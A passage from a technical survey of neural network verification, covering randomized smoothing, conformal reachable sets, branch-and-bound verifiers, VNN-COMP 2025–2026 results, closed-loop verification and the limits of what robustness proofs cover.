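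Some methods get stronger guarantees from samples. With a valid Lipschitz constant, finitely many runs give deterministic bounds on the output at every input. Randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published for classifiers in 2019, gives a guarantee against every adversarial change to the input within a certain distance, but only for a modified classifier.

The smoothed classifier g adds random noise to the input many times and outputs the class that the original classifier f gives most often:

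g(x) = the class c with the largest probability P(f(x + η) = c), where η ~ N(0, σ²I).

The noise η changes each input value independently, with standard deviation σ. Suppose f gives class A to a share p of the noisy copies of x, with p above one half. Then g gives class A to every input within the Euclidean distance

r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

of x, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

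When an adversary moves x, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and some copies leave the region where f gives class A. The most copies leave when the region has a flat boundary and the cloud moves straight towards it. Even then, after a move of length r, the share in class A is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which is above one half as long as r is below σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

A program has to estimate p from samples. If 6,905 noisy copies all get class A, the formula from the previous subsection gives p > 0.999 with 99.9 per cent confidence, so r = 3.09σ. With 100,000 copies, r rises only to 3.81σ. The remaining 0.1 per cent is the probability that the noise samples were unrepresentative and the program issued a certificate it should have withheld. This probability of error differs from the statistical claim about D, which allows a share of the inputs to be unsafe. *Soundness and Completeness*, an online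 guide to the field, defines probabilistic certification in this way, with an error level, such as 0.001, that the user sets in advance.

However, the certificate applies to the smoothed classifier g, not to f. In the one-input example with σ = 0.1, only 38 per cent of the noisy copies of x = 0.5, the middle of class B, fall between 0.45 and 0.55, so g outputs class A there, as it does everywhere else. g is perfectly robust because smoothing has removed class B from its outputs, while f still has a class B. To benefit from the guarantee, a user has to deploy g, which takes many runs of f for each decision, and accept wrong answers wherever class B was right. The deployed program also estimates g from samples, which adds a small chance of error to each answer.

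### Reachable sets that hold with high probability

Conformal prediction, or conformal inference, uses samples to construct a set that resembles an over-approximation of the network's outputs but may leave out a small share of them. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) calls this a probabilistic reachable set. The user chooses a distribution W over X and a probability, called the coverage. For a random input drawn from W, the set contains the network's output with at least that probability.

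The basic method has four steps:

1. Draw m inputs from W (the calibration samples) and run the network on them.
2. Give each output a score, such as its distance from a fixed centre.
3. Sort the scores and take the ℓ-th smallest as the threshold.
4. Return the set of all outputs whose score is at most the threshold.

Hashemi and colleagues use m = 8,000 and ℓ = 7,999 for a coverage of 99.9 per cent. The set falls short of this coverage only if at most one of the 8,000 samples landed among the 0.1 per cent of outputs with the highest scores. The probability of that is

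0.999⁸⁰⁰⁰ + 8,000 · 0.001 · 0.999⁷⁹⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0003 + 0.0027 = 0.003.

This gives the 99.7 per cent confidence that they report. If the threshold were the largest score, only the first term would remain, giving the same formula as for safe samples. Conformal prediction uses the same kind of count, but it chooses the set from the data, whereas a statistical test starts with a given safe output set Y.

With uniform inputs and 85 per cent coverage, the ideal interval for the one-input example is [0, 0.025], because the output exceeds 0.025 for exactly 15 per cent of the inputs. The whole interval belongs to class A, although a tenth of the inputs are in class B. In the ten-input network, the set with 99.9 per cent coverage is almost always the single output 0. Such a set can leave out outputs in R, and it can include outputs that the network never produces.

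Hashemi and colleagues apply the idea to segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel of an image. One of their networks processes street scenes of 720 × 960 pixels, with 12 classes per pixel, giving about 8.3 million outputs. If each pixel is certified separately and each of the 691,200 certificates may fail with probability 0.001, the standard bound on the probability that at least one fails is 691. This bound is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. Computing a single set for all outputs together avoids the problem.

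A box around 8.3 million outputs would be very loose, so the method builds a tighter shape. It runs the network on up to 4,000 sampled inputs, compresses the outputs to fewer dimensions, and forms the smallest convex set that contains the compressed outputs. A step called the clipping block moves any new output to the nearest point of this set. The method then measures how far the clipped and decompressed outputs are from the real ones on the 8,000 calibration samples, and enlarges the set accordingly. A pixel counts as robust if the lowest score of its original class in the resulting set is above the highest score of every other class.

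The street-scene network has 12.5 million parameters, and an analysis took 18 minutes on average. Hashemi and colleagues say that existing deterministic methods do not scale to such networks. They call the altered images adversarial examples, but the guarantee covers only random alterations. In one experiment, the alterations darken chosen bright pixels by varying amounts. For a random darkening from W, the network's output stays inside the set with probability 99.9 per cent, but an adversary who picks the amounts may choose one of the exceptions.

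Conformal prediction can also be one part of a reachability analysis. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses it this way for controllers that first extract a quantity, such as a car's position in its lane, from sensor data. The reachability analysis covers the controller and the known dynamics. The resulting sets contain the system's states with high probability over random starting conditions and noise.

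NNV, the tool that uses star sets, included a conformal method in the 2025 verification competition, citing *Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks*, which describes the predecessor of the clipping block. In that earlier version, a small ReLU network approximates the large one. NNV computes the small network's reachable set as usual, and conformal prediction adds a margin for the difference between the two networks. NNV's developers state in the competition report that the method scales better to large networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

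Under the scoring rules that Kaulen and colleagues describe, a correct "holds" verdict earns ten points, and the organisers treat the verdict as wrong if another tool produces a valid counterexample. A "holds" that is only very probable therefore earns as much as a proof unless another tool refutes it. The published totals list 747 "holds" verdicts for NNV in the regular track but do not separate them by method.

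### The gap between attacks and proofs

Attacks and verification together give bounds on a network's robust accuracy on a test set, which is the share of inputs it classifies correctly under every permitted change. Li, Xie and Li (2020) describe verification as providing a lower bound against any attack, under stated conditions. Attacks provide an upper bound. If a network classifies all of 100 images correctly, an attack changes the class of 30 and a verifier proves 50 robust, then its robust accuracy is between 50 and 70 per cent. For each of the remaining 20 images, either the attack missed a change that alters the class or the verifier failed to prove that the network is robust.

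One benchmark in the 2025 competition consists almost entirely of such undecided cases. Its networks are two small vision transformers, a type of image classifier whose operations are harder to enclose than ReLU layers. The α,β-CROWN team, which develops a leading verifier, took CIFAR-10 photographs and allowed each pixel value to change by 1/255. They removed every image for which PGD found an adversarial example in 1,000 restarts of 100 steps, and every image they could prove robust with a fast linear relaxation. They kept 100 of the remaining images per network. These images show that 100,000 gradient steps and a quick proof attempt can both fail on the same image, even when each pixel value can change by only one grey level.

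The number of cases a slower verifier can decide depends on the size of X. *FocusBranch* (2026) concerns attackers who can change a few pixels by any amount. A 28 × 28 image has about 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels, so testing them one by one is impractical. With a time limit of 30 minutes for most networks, the tool verified 99.8 per cent of the candidate cases when three pixels could change, 98.8 per cent with four and 86.6 per cent with five. Over all settings, it verified 2,799 of 3,189 cases and left the other 12 per cent undecided.

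Bosman and colleagues study the maximum safe radius, which they call the critical ε and measure by the largest change to any pixel. They bound it from below by running a complete verifier at several values of ε in parallel and narrowing the range. This worked for 12 widely used MNIST classifiers, but for some CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign networks, complete verification took too much computation to give dependable results. Bosman and colleagues also cite a 2019 study by Tjeng and colleagues, who found a significant gap between the smallest adversarial change and the certified lower bound in every case examined.

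Part of the gap between sampled and verified results comes from the verifiers' loose approximations. *Cascading Robustness Verification* points out that this looseness can make a single verifier underestimate robustness, and proposes combining several. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) measures the looseness for individual cases. It takes the smallest margin found by sampling, subtracts the lower bound from interval arithmetic, and divides the difference by the size of the sampled margin.

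For the claim y ≤ 2.5 in the two-input example, the smallest sampled margin is 2.5 − 2 = 0.5, while interval arithmetic gives a lower bound on the margin of 2.5 − 4 = −1.5. The ratio of the gap between these two numbers to the sampled margin is 2 / 0.5 = 4. For y ≤ 3.5, the ratio is 2 / 1.5 ≈ 1.33. When the sampled margin is positive, a ratio above 1 means that the interval bound is negative and doesn't prove the claim. A large ratio suggests that a tighter verifier might succeed, though the sampled margin may be too optimistic.

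### The case for testing

Testing works on networks that are too large for any verifier. Bosman and colleagues note that networks can have billions of parameters and that current verifiers do not scale to state-of-the-art networks. According to *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), complete verifiers struggle because their running time grows exponentially, and incomplete ones lose too much precision in deep networks. Verifiers are even more limited for global robustness, which concerns all inputs instead of the neighbourhood of one. *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* reports that formal methods for global robustness can handle networks with only a few hundred parameters, while attacks scale easily to large networks.

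A test can also cover the deployed system, including its camera, its image processing and its rounding errors. A verifier analyses a mathematical description of the network, which may differ slightly from what the hardware computes. The organisers of the 2025 competition found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another because of rounding. A test run on a particular machine shows what that machine does with the tested input.

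Proponents of verification reply that these advantages help testers find faults but not show that there are none. The competition gives some evidence of how unreliable a "holds" verdict from samples can be. One entrant, SobolBox, spreads its samples evenly over the input set, improves the most extreme ones by local search, and checks the resulting output range against the property. Its developer describes its "holds" verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound".

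When the organisers checked counterexamples strictly, 55 of SobolBox's results were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. When they allowed a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, that number rose by 382 to 437, and SobolBox's accepted "holds" verdicts fell by the same amount, from 1,122 to 740. About a third of the "holds" verdicts accepted under the strict check therefore failed the tolerant one. No other tool had more than 20 errors under either check. Some of the 382 cases may be borderline, with outputs that cross the limit only by a rounding error, but a sound verifier should not return "holds" when a clear counterexample exists.

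The objection about size is harder to answer. One response is to verify a small component that protects a larger one. The developers of safeNLP, another benchmark in the competition, suggest that verified networks could screen the inputs of larger language systems. Their two networks have only 128 hidden neurons each. But a much larger language model first turns sentences into the vectors these networks receive, and the proof does not cover that step.

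Testing and enclosure can also be combined. Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry (2025), in *RampoNN*, look for faults in control software for a water tank and a car engine. They first use a neural model of the physical system to enclose what can happen under whole groups of control decisions, and discard the groups that are provably safe. They then concentrate the search for counterexamples on the remaining groups. They report that this speeds up the discovery of faults by up to 98 per cent.

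## Verifiers that combine reachable sets with search, and how they perform now

RampoNN uses enclosures to discard provably safe cases and then searches the rest. The most successful verifiers for networks alone work in a similar way. When a bound is too loose to decide a claim, they split the problem into cases, bound each one, and split again any case whose bound is still too loose. This procedure, called branch and bound, can remove the looseness that kept intervals, zonotopes and linear relaxation from proving y ≤ 2.5 in the two-input example.

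### Reachability, optimisation and search

Liu and colleagues classify verifiers by the techniques they use. Reachability methods pass a set through the network layer by layer. Optimisation methods treat the network as a list of constraints and look for the input that violates the claim most. Some solve for that input directly, while dual methods find multipliers that combine the constraints into a bound, as the quadratic method from the section on reachable sets does. Search methods go through cases to find a counterexample, usually using reachability or optimisation to guide the search.

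| Approach | Examples |
|---|---|
| Reachability | ExactReach, MaxSens, AI2, NNV |
| Optimisation | NSVerify, MIPVerify, ConvDual |
| Search with reachability | ReluVal, Neurify, DLV, CROWN, nnenum |
| Search with optimisation | Reluplex, Marabou, Sherlock, BaB |

The survey dates from 2020, and its categories have become less distinct since then. NNV now looks for counterexamples by simulation before it computes any reachable set. α,β-CROWN, the most successful verifier of recent years, uses all three techniques.

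Unlike most verifiers in its group, DLV searches single activations in the hidden layers, so each run of the network checks only one point. ReluVal, by contrast, splits the input set into boxes and bounds the outputs of each box. If the bound for a box lies inside the safe output set Y, ReluVal has verified all of the infinitely many inputs in that box.

### Mixed-integer encodings

For a ReLU whose input a lies between l < 0 and u > 0, an optimisation method can describe the output h exactly with one extra variable δ, which must be either 0 or 1:

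h ≥ 0, h ≥ a, h ≤ uδ, h ≤ a − l(1 − δ).

With δ = 1, the last constraint becomes h ≤ a, so h = a and the ReLU is active. With δ = 0, the third constraint becomes h ≤ 0, so h = 0 and the ReLU is inactive. A mixed-integer solver can then find the largest output over all inputs and all values of the δ's. MIPVerify and NSVerify work this way. If the largest output violates the claim, the solution includes the input that produces it, which is a counterexample.

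The solver rarely has to try all 2ᵏ combinations for k ReLUs. It first lets every δ take any value between 0 and 1, which gives exactly the triangle bound, and then fixes the δ's one at a time where the result is too loose. In the two-input example, this goes as follows:

- With both δ's free, the bound is 3.
- With δ₁ = 0, the first ReLU contributes nothing and the second at most 2, so the bound is 2.
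- With δ₁ = 1, the bound is still 3. The relaxation reaches it at (1, 1), where it lets the second ReLU output 1 although its true output is 0.
- With δ₁ = 1 and δ₂ fixed at either value, the bound is 2.

Every case now has a bound of 2, which proves y ≤ 2.5 and also the exact limit, y ≤ 2.

The encoding requires valid values for l and u, and loose values weaken it. With only the limits −10 and 10 for a and b, the solver's first bound would be 11 instead of 3. Mixed-integer verifiers therefore usually begin with a reachability analysis that bounds every neuron. According to the developers' description in Kaulen and colleagues, α,β-CROWN uses a mixed-integer encoding for smaller networks and takes l and u from α-CROWN, its linear relaxation with optimised slopes.

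### Reluplex and Marabou

Reluplex delays splitting as long as possible. It extends the simplex algorithm, which solves linear programs by keeping a trial value for every variable and repairing violated constraints one at a time. Reluplex first satisfies the linear constraints while ignoring the relation between each ReLU's input and output, then repairs the ReLUs whose values violate that relation.

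To prove y ≤ 2.5 in the two-input example, it can check whether y = h₁ + h₂ can be 2.5 or more. Suppose it first tries x = (0, 0), h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 0.5. The first ReLU is wrong because its input a is 0 but its output h₁ is 2. Raising a to 2 fixes this and moves x to (1, 1). Now the second ReLU is wrong because its input b is 0 but its output h₂ is 0.5. Raising b to 0.5 moves x to, say, (1, 0.5), where a is only 1.5, so the first ReLU is wrong again.

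When repairs of the same ReLU keep failing, Reluplex splits it into its two states:

- If the first ReLU is inactive, h₁ = 0, so h₂ would have to be at least 2.5. Its upper limit is 2.
- If the first ReLU is active, h₁ is at most 2, so h₂ has to be at least 0.5. A positive output means that the second ReLU is active as well. Then y = a + b = 2x₁, and x₁ would have to be at least 1.25, outside the input set.

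Both cases are impossible, so the claim holds. One split was enough because the bounds determined the state of the second ReLU. Deductions like this help explain how Reluplex could prove the ACAS Xu property φ₃ with an average of 1,240 splits per network, where each network has 300 ReLUs.

Marabou, which Katz and colleagues presented in 2019 as the successor to Reluplex, keeps this core. It also handles other piecewise linear functions, such as the maximum of several values, and can divide the input set into parts and work on them in parallel. Like reachability methods, it propagates bounds through the whole network, using linear bounds to determine as many ReLU states as possible without splitting.

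NeuralSAT, a newer tool from George Mason University, uses another idea from SMT solvers. When it finds that a combination of ReLU states is impossible, it records this as a logical clause and skips every later case with the same combination. In the example, it could record that no counterexample has the first ReLU inactive. It checks individual cases with an over-approximation of the network.

### Branch and bound on linear bounds

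ReluVal (2018) represents each neuron as a linear formula in the inputs while the ReLUs are stable, and uses plain intervals when they are not. If the resulting bound is too loose, ReluVal halves the input box, preferably along an input that strongly influences the output. Neurify, published the same year, replaces the intervals with linear relaxation and splits on unstable ReLUs instead of inputs.

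The two-input example needs only two cuts of the input square to prove y ≤ 2.5 with linear relaxation. On the whole square, both hidden values a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂ range from −2 to 2, and the bound is 3. Cut the square at x₁ = 0. In the left half, a and b range from −2 to 1, so the upper lines are h₁ ≤ (a + 2)/3 and h₂ ≤ (b + 2)/3. Since a + b = 2x₁, adding them gives

y ≤ (2x₁ + 4)/3 ≤ 4/3,

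and the left half needs no further work. In the right half, a and b range from −1 to 2, and the same calculation gives

y ≤ (4x₁ + 4)/3 ≤ 8/3,

which is still above 2.5. So cut the right half at x₂ = 0. In the upper quadrant, a is never negative, so the first ReLU is active throughout and needs no relaxation. The second has an input between −1 and 1, and so

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 ≤ 2.5.

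The lower quadrant is its mirror image and gives the same bound.

| Part of the input square | Upper bound on y | Proves y ≤ 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole square | 3 | no |
| Left half (x₁ ≤ 0) | 4/3 | yes |
| Right half (x₁ ≥ 0) | 8/3 | no |
| Upper right quadrant | 5/2 | yes |
| Lower right quadrant | 5/2 | yes |

Splitting the left half into quadrants as well would still give a proof, but branch and bound avoids the extra work by splitting only where the bound is too loose.

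Splitting the inputs will never prove the exact limit, y ≤ 2, because every box that contains the corner (1, 1) also contains points on both sides of the line x₁ = x₂, where the second ReLU switches. For a square box with side s at this corner, the bound is 2 + s/2, which exceeds 2 however small the box is. In the mixed-integer calculation, splitting on the ReLUs proved y ≤ 2 after two splits. Splitting on the ReLUs always finishes, because the network is linear once every ReLU has a fixed state, but it can take up to 2ᵏ cases, which fits the proof that the problem is NP-complete. Kaulen and colleagues report that PyRAT, a French tool based on zonotopes, splits on inputs for smaller networks and on neurons for larger ReLU networks.

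A fast method such as CROWN has a difficulty with ReLU splits, because it takes the largest value of its final linear function over the original input box. Consider the one-input example in the case where the first ReLU is active and the other two are inactive. Then x lies between 0.4 and 0.5 and the output is x − 0.4, so the true maximum is 0.1. Over the original box [0, 1], however, x − 0.4 reaches 0.6. β-CROWN repairs this without a linear program. In this case 0.5 − x is never negative, so adding any non-negative multiple of it to an upper bound gives another valid upper bound:

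f(x) ≤ x − 0.4 + β(0.5 − x), with β ≥ 0.

With β = 1, x cancels and the bound is exactly 0.1.

α,β-CROWN gets its name from the slopes α of the lower lines and the multipliers β for the splits. It adjusts both by gradient steps to tighten the bounds. The computation consists mostly of matrix multiplications, so a graphics processor (GPU) can bound many cases at once.

Its developers have also added cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that every real activation satisfies but some points of the relaxation do not. Another addition, GenBaB, extends the splitting to functions other than ReLU, such as sigmoid and sine. Clip-and-Verify, new in 2025, removes parts of a case that the bounds have already shown to be safe. Kaulen and colleagues report that it reduced the total running time by more than half in one application.

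### The verification competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared these tools every year since 2020. An instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances. The organisers run all tools on rented machines of equal cost, though each team chooses between a machine with many processor cores and one with a GPU. The time limits in a benchmark can add up to at most six hours.

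A correct "holds" or "violated" earns ten points, a wrong one loses 150, and "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing. Guessing therefore raises a tool's expected score only if its guesses are right more than 93.75 per cent of the time. The best tool on each benchmark scores 100 and the others score proportionally, so a benchmark with 12 instances counts as much as one with 1,080.

In 2025, the regular track had 16 benchmarks, each chosen by at least half of the participants, and an extended track had nine more. The networks ranged from 275 parameters, for a model of a small aircraft and its controller, to 138 million, for VGG16. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000, and the classifiers for CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, have 2.5 to 3.8 million. The 2026 edition had 13 tools and 24 benchmarks in the regular track (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International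 Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The table shows the tools that entered both years and Vibecheck, a newcomer. It leaves out SobolBox, which does not compute proofs.

| Tool | Main technique | Score 2025 (of 1,600) | Score 2026 (of 2,400) | Instances solved 2026 (of 3,373) | Wrong results 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | linear bounds with splitting | 1,566.9 | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
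| Vibecheck | mixture of techniques | – | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | zonotopes with splitting | 1,228.4 | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | clause learning with enclosures | 1,430.2 | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| NNV | star sets | 796.4 | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |
| CORA | zonotopes with splitting | 987.2 | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 1 |
| nnenum | star sets with splitting | 740.3 | 489.3 | 1,378 | 58 |

(The 2025 scores come from the stricter of two checks on counterexamples, because some counterexamples depended on rounding.)

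α,β-CROWN won both years with about 98 per cent of the possible score. Both competition reports conclude that the best tools use branch and bound with linear bounds on a GPU.

Penalties for wrong results changed the ranking in 2026. NeuralSAT solved 963 of the 1,080 instances of safeNLP, the benchmark about screening sentences, but scored zero on it because it lost 12,900 points for 86 wrong results. Without its penalties, it would have finished third. Wrong results include "violated" verdicts without a valid counterexample as well as false proofs. Agate, an unfinished tool that came last, had 955 wrong results, which its developer blames on a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples.

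Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, the 2026 runner-up, in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code. It combines zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming and linear bounds with its own branch-and-bound solver for GPUs. It incurred no penalties in the regular track. This is good evidence that the program works but does not prove that it is sound, because the competition can expose a false "holds" only if another tool finds a counterexample or the way the instance was built reveals the right answer.

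Some instances in the SoundnessBench benchmark have counterexamples deliberately made hard for gradient-based attacks to find. α,β-CROWN solved 59 of the benchmark's 60 instances but got the other one wrong, so it scored lower than Vibecheck, which solved 53 and left the rest undecided.

### Where the set-based tools stand

NNV, developed at Vanderbilt University, is the closest to the field's original method of computing reachable sets. It first runs a fixed number of simulations to look for a counterexample. If it finds none, it pushes a star set through the network with a coarse relaxation, then with a tighter one, and finally, where possible, exactly. In exact mode, it can return the complete set of inputs that violate a property instead of a single counterexample. It also handles recurrent networks, segmentation networks and networks that act as controllers.

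NNV came fifth in the regular track in both years, although a more tolerant check of counterexamples would have put it sixth in 2025, behind nnenum. It solved 1,101 instances that year, the fewest of the seven tools, but scored on 15 of the 16 benchmarks. Some of its "holds" verdicts may be only probabilistic, because NNV can use conformal prediction to reach them.

In 2026, NNV solved 177 of the 186 ACAS Xu instances, but it was slow. On the first 45, it took 19 to 98 seconds each and left one undecided, while PyRAT took 1.1 to 2.8 seconds each. Except for the conformal method, NNV runs only on CPUs.

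Zonotopes alone do not explain CORA's position, since PyRAT also uses them and came third twice. The tools near the top combine their sets or bounds with a fast search. The results of SuperSimple, which Konstantin Kaulen wrote as a baseline, give an idea of how much the search contributes, because SuperSimple never splits. It runs a PGD attack, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and returns "unknown" if these do not settle the instance. Ladner and colleagues credit it with 1,007 "violated" verdicts, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, but only 544 "holds" verdicts, compared with 1,982.

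That comparison makes splitting look more important than it is, because SuperSimple ran without a GPU and several benchmarks exclude properties that a plain linear relaxation can prove. On the ACAS Xu benchmark, which does not exclude them, SuperSimple proved 54 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 139. Attacks and a single relaxation therefore find many of the faults, but branch and bound produces a large share of the proofs.

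### What has become possible, and what still takes too long

In 2017, Reluplex took about eight hours to prove φ₃ on 42 ACAS Xu networks and ran out of time on φ₇. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck solved all 186 ACAS Xu instances, including φ₇, with a time limit of 116 seconds per instance. Faster hardware accounts for part of this progress.

DLV and the competition's verifiers have both been tested on the VGG16 architecture. The competition's benchmark has 18 properties of a VGG16 network, covering changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. α,β-CROWN proved all 18, Vibecheck 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT 15 each. A "holds" result from α,β-CROWN covers every image in the input set, whereas DLV's "safe" verdict on a street sign covered only the changes it had tried. The benchmark's input sets are, however, small neighbourhoods of single photographs.

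A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The two vision transformers in the competition have at most 76,000 parameters each, yet α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of their 200 properties, which the α,β-CROWN team had selected to be hard. ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, returned "holds" for all 200. This result is hard to evaluate because no tool found a counterexample, so a program that always returned "holds" would have scored just as well. The benchmark contains hardly any instances with known counterexamples, and its developers warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers.

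Even the same function can be easy or hard to verify, depending on how the network computes it. ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that the outputs stay the same but more ReLUs are unstable. For instance, an always-active ReLU with input z can become

ReLU(z − c) − ReLU(c − z) + c,

which equals z for every c. If c lies inside the range of z, two unstable ReLUs now do the work of one stable ReLU. On a benchmark of original and rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck still solved all 120 instances, while PyRAT solved 94 and NNV 57.

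Networks trained to be robust can also be slow to verify. Kaulen trained six image classifiers with a method that makes robustness easier to prove, and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, 2,994 of the 60,000 runs ended without a verdict, including 14 per cent of those for one network. For the competition he selected 60 instances of varying difficulty, including 18 that had timed out and 18 that had taken between 100 and 1,000 seconds. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60, more than any other tool.

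### Closed loops

A verifier normally asks about one run of a network. When a network steers a car or an aircraft, its output changes the situation it faces next, and an output that is acceptable on its own may lead to a collision twenty steps later. Let sₜ be the state of the system at step t, for instance its position and speed, let f be the network, and let g describe how the system responds:

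sₜ₊₁ = g(sₜ, f(sₜ)).

The verifier starts with the set S₀ of possible initial states and computes sets S₁, S₂ and so on, where Sₜ₊₁ must contain g(s, f(s)) for every s in Sₜ. The system is safe for T steps if none of these sets contains an unsafe state. Real vehicles keep moving between the controller's decisions, so the verifier must enclose that motion too.

Each set is the input to the next step, so approximation errors accumulate. A small example shows how fast this can happen. Let the state be a single number between −1 and 1, let the network be

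f(s) = ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s),

which always equals s, and let the system move by sₜ₊₁ = sₜ − ½f(sₜ). The state halves at every step, and after ten steps it lies within 0.001 of zero.

Interval arithmetic gives the exact range of the network's output, [−1, 1], but does not track how the output depends on the state. It therefore allows the state to be 1 while the output is −1, and computes [−1.5, 1.5] for the next step. The interval grows by half at each step, reaching about [−58, 58] after ten steps.

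Linear relaxation keeps some of the connection between the state s and f(s). If s lies between −r and r, linear relaxation can show that f(s) is within r/2 of s, so the next state lies between −¾r and ¾r. After ten steps, the bound is 0.056, which is still 58 times too large, but the computed sets shrink, as the true ones do. The set computed after one step lies inside the initial set, [−1, 1], so the same argument applies at every later step, and the state can never leave [−1, 1].

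Splitting helps here too, but the computation it requires adds up over time, because cases from one step may need further splits at the next. Specialised tools for closed loops have their own competition. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents the 2026 results, in which four tools, CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach, competed on 12 benchmarks.

A verifier can avoid long chains of reachable sets by proving a property of a single step that guarantees how the system behaves in all later steps. A Lyapunov function V assigns each state a number that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. If every step lowers V, the system approaches the target. One small network can combine the controller, the system and V, so checking that every step lowers V becomes an ordinary verification problem.

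The 2026 competition had a benchmark of this kind, with 80 properties of a controller for a quadrotor (a small aircraft with four propellers) that moves in two dimensions. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each solved all 80, proving 68 and finding counterexamples to 12. NNV solved nine and PyRAT eight, but neither proved any property. The network has only 275 parameters and six inputs. The benchmark's developers avoided trigonometric functions by replacing the equations of motion with a ReLU network trained to approximate them, so the 68 proofs apply to that approximation.

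## What a proof about a reachable set leaves out

The 68 quadrotor proofs don't establish how closely the ReLU network follows the equations of motion, or how closely those equations describe a real aircraft. Every proof that R lies inside Y is similarly limited to one function f, one input set X and one safe output set Y, all of which people have to choose. A correct proof can mislead them if X omits inputs the system will receive, Y contains harmful outputs, or the program in the product doesn't compute f.

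### A small ball instead of "looks the same"

DLV relied on people to judge which images look alike. Most later work replaces that judgment with a single number ε, which is a poor substitute. If a white digit on a black background shifts by one pixel, a person would hardly notice, but some pixels at the edges of the strokes go from black to white, so the distance for p = ∞ is 1, the largest possible. A proof that a network is robust within 1/255 therefore doesn't cover the shifted digit, and the network may misclassify it. Enlarging the ball to include the shifted digit doesn't help, because the ball would then contain every possible image, and no useful classifier gives all of those the same class.

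A proof for one photograph also doesn't cover any other photograph. The usual remedy is to attempt the proof for each image in a test set and count the successes. For one of Kaulen's CIFAR-10 classifiers, Ladner and colleagues list an ordinary accuracy of 83.5 per cent and a certified accuracy of 66.0 per cent at ε = 2/255. Certified accuracy counts only images that the network provably classifies correctly throughout the ball. For the same architecture trained for ε = 8/255, the figures fall to 57.2 and 35.5 per cent. Both measures describe only the test images, so any conclusion about new photographs is again statistical.

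Some benchmarks replace the ball with changes that happen in the world. In MetaRoom, a robot's camera moves while it looks at an object indoors. X is the box between the lowest and highest values that each pixel takes during the movement. This box contains every picture the moving camera can take, along with many it can't, so a proof covers the whole movement, but the extra pictures may make the proof harder to find. The movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees.

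Another benchmark places a generative network in front of a digit classifier. The generator takes an image and a few numbers that describe a distortion, here a slant, and outputs the distorted image. The verifier lets those numbers vary within a ball and checks the class that the classifier assigns. This can cover changes that a small ball around the image would not contain. However, the proof applies to the slanted digits that the generator produces, and nobody has proved that these include the slanted digits people write.

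Properties need not be about robustness. Collins Aerospace contributed networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft components from sensor data. Some of the properties for these networks require the estimate to stay within an expected range whenever the inputs lie in given ranges. Others require it to be monotonic, meaning that it moves in only one direction as certain inputs increase. An engineer can judge such requirements without deciding which inputs look similar.

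Monotonicity compares two inputs, so it doesn't fit the form "x ∈ X ⇒ f(x) ∈ Y" directly. A verifier can run two copies of the network side by side:

F(x, x′) = f(x′) − f(x), for all pairs with x ≤ x′,

and prove that F is never negative. The output of the two-input example never falls when x₁ rises and x₂ stays fixed. But interval arithmetic puts each copy's output in [0, 4] and the difference in [−4, 4], which proves nothing, because it ignores the connection between the two inputs. The PyRAT developers credit their zonotopes, which keep such connections, with making these properties accessible to their tool. The competition's file format could not even express properties of several copies of a network until a new version appeared in 2026.

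For robots, the requirement often concerns a sequence of actions. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. In its example, a robot must keep returning to two offices, must never enter a conference room while it is busy, and must visit the break room at least once. A finite chain of reachable sets can prove the conference-room rule for the first T steps. The requirement to keep returning to the offices has no last step, so proving it takes an argument about all future time.

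Temporal logic makes the requirement precise but doesn't define the basic facts the requirement refers to. Someone still has to define "busy", and if a classifier uses camera images to determine whether the room is busy, someone must again decide which images should count as the same.

### Real numbers and computer numbers

Most verifiers treat f as a function of real numbers, but computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds the result of every operation to a limited number of digits. The order in which numbers are added can therefore change the result. In the usual 64-bit format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A neuron may add up thousands of products, in an order that depends on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the program handles at once.

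In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) turned floating-point error into a practical attack on verification. They presented techniques that efficiently find evidence that two verifiers are unsound, and complained that researchers had paid too little attention to the problem.

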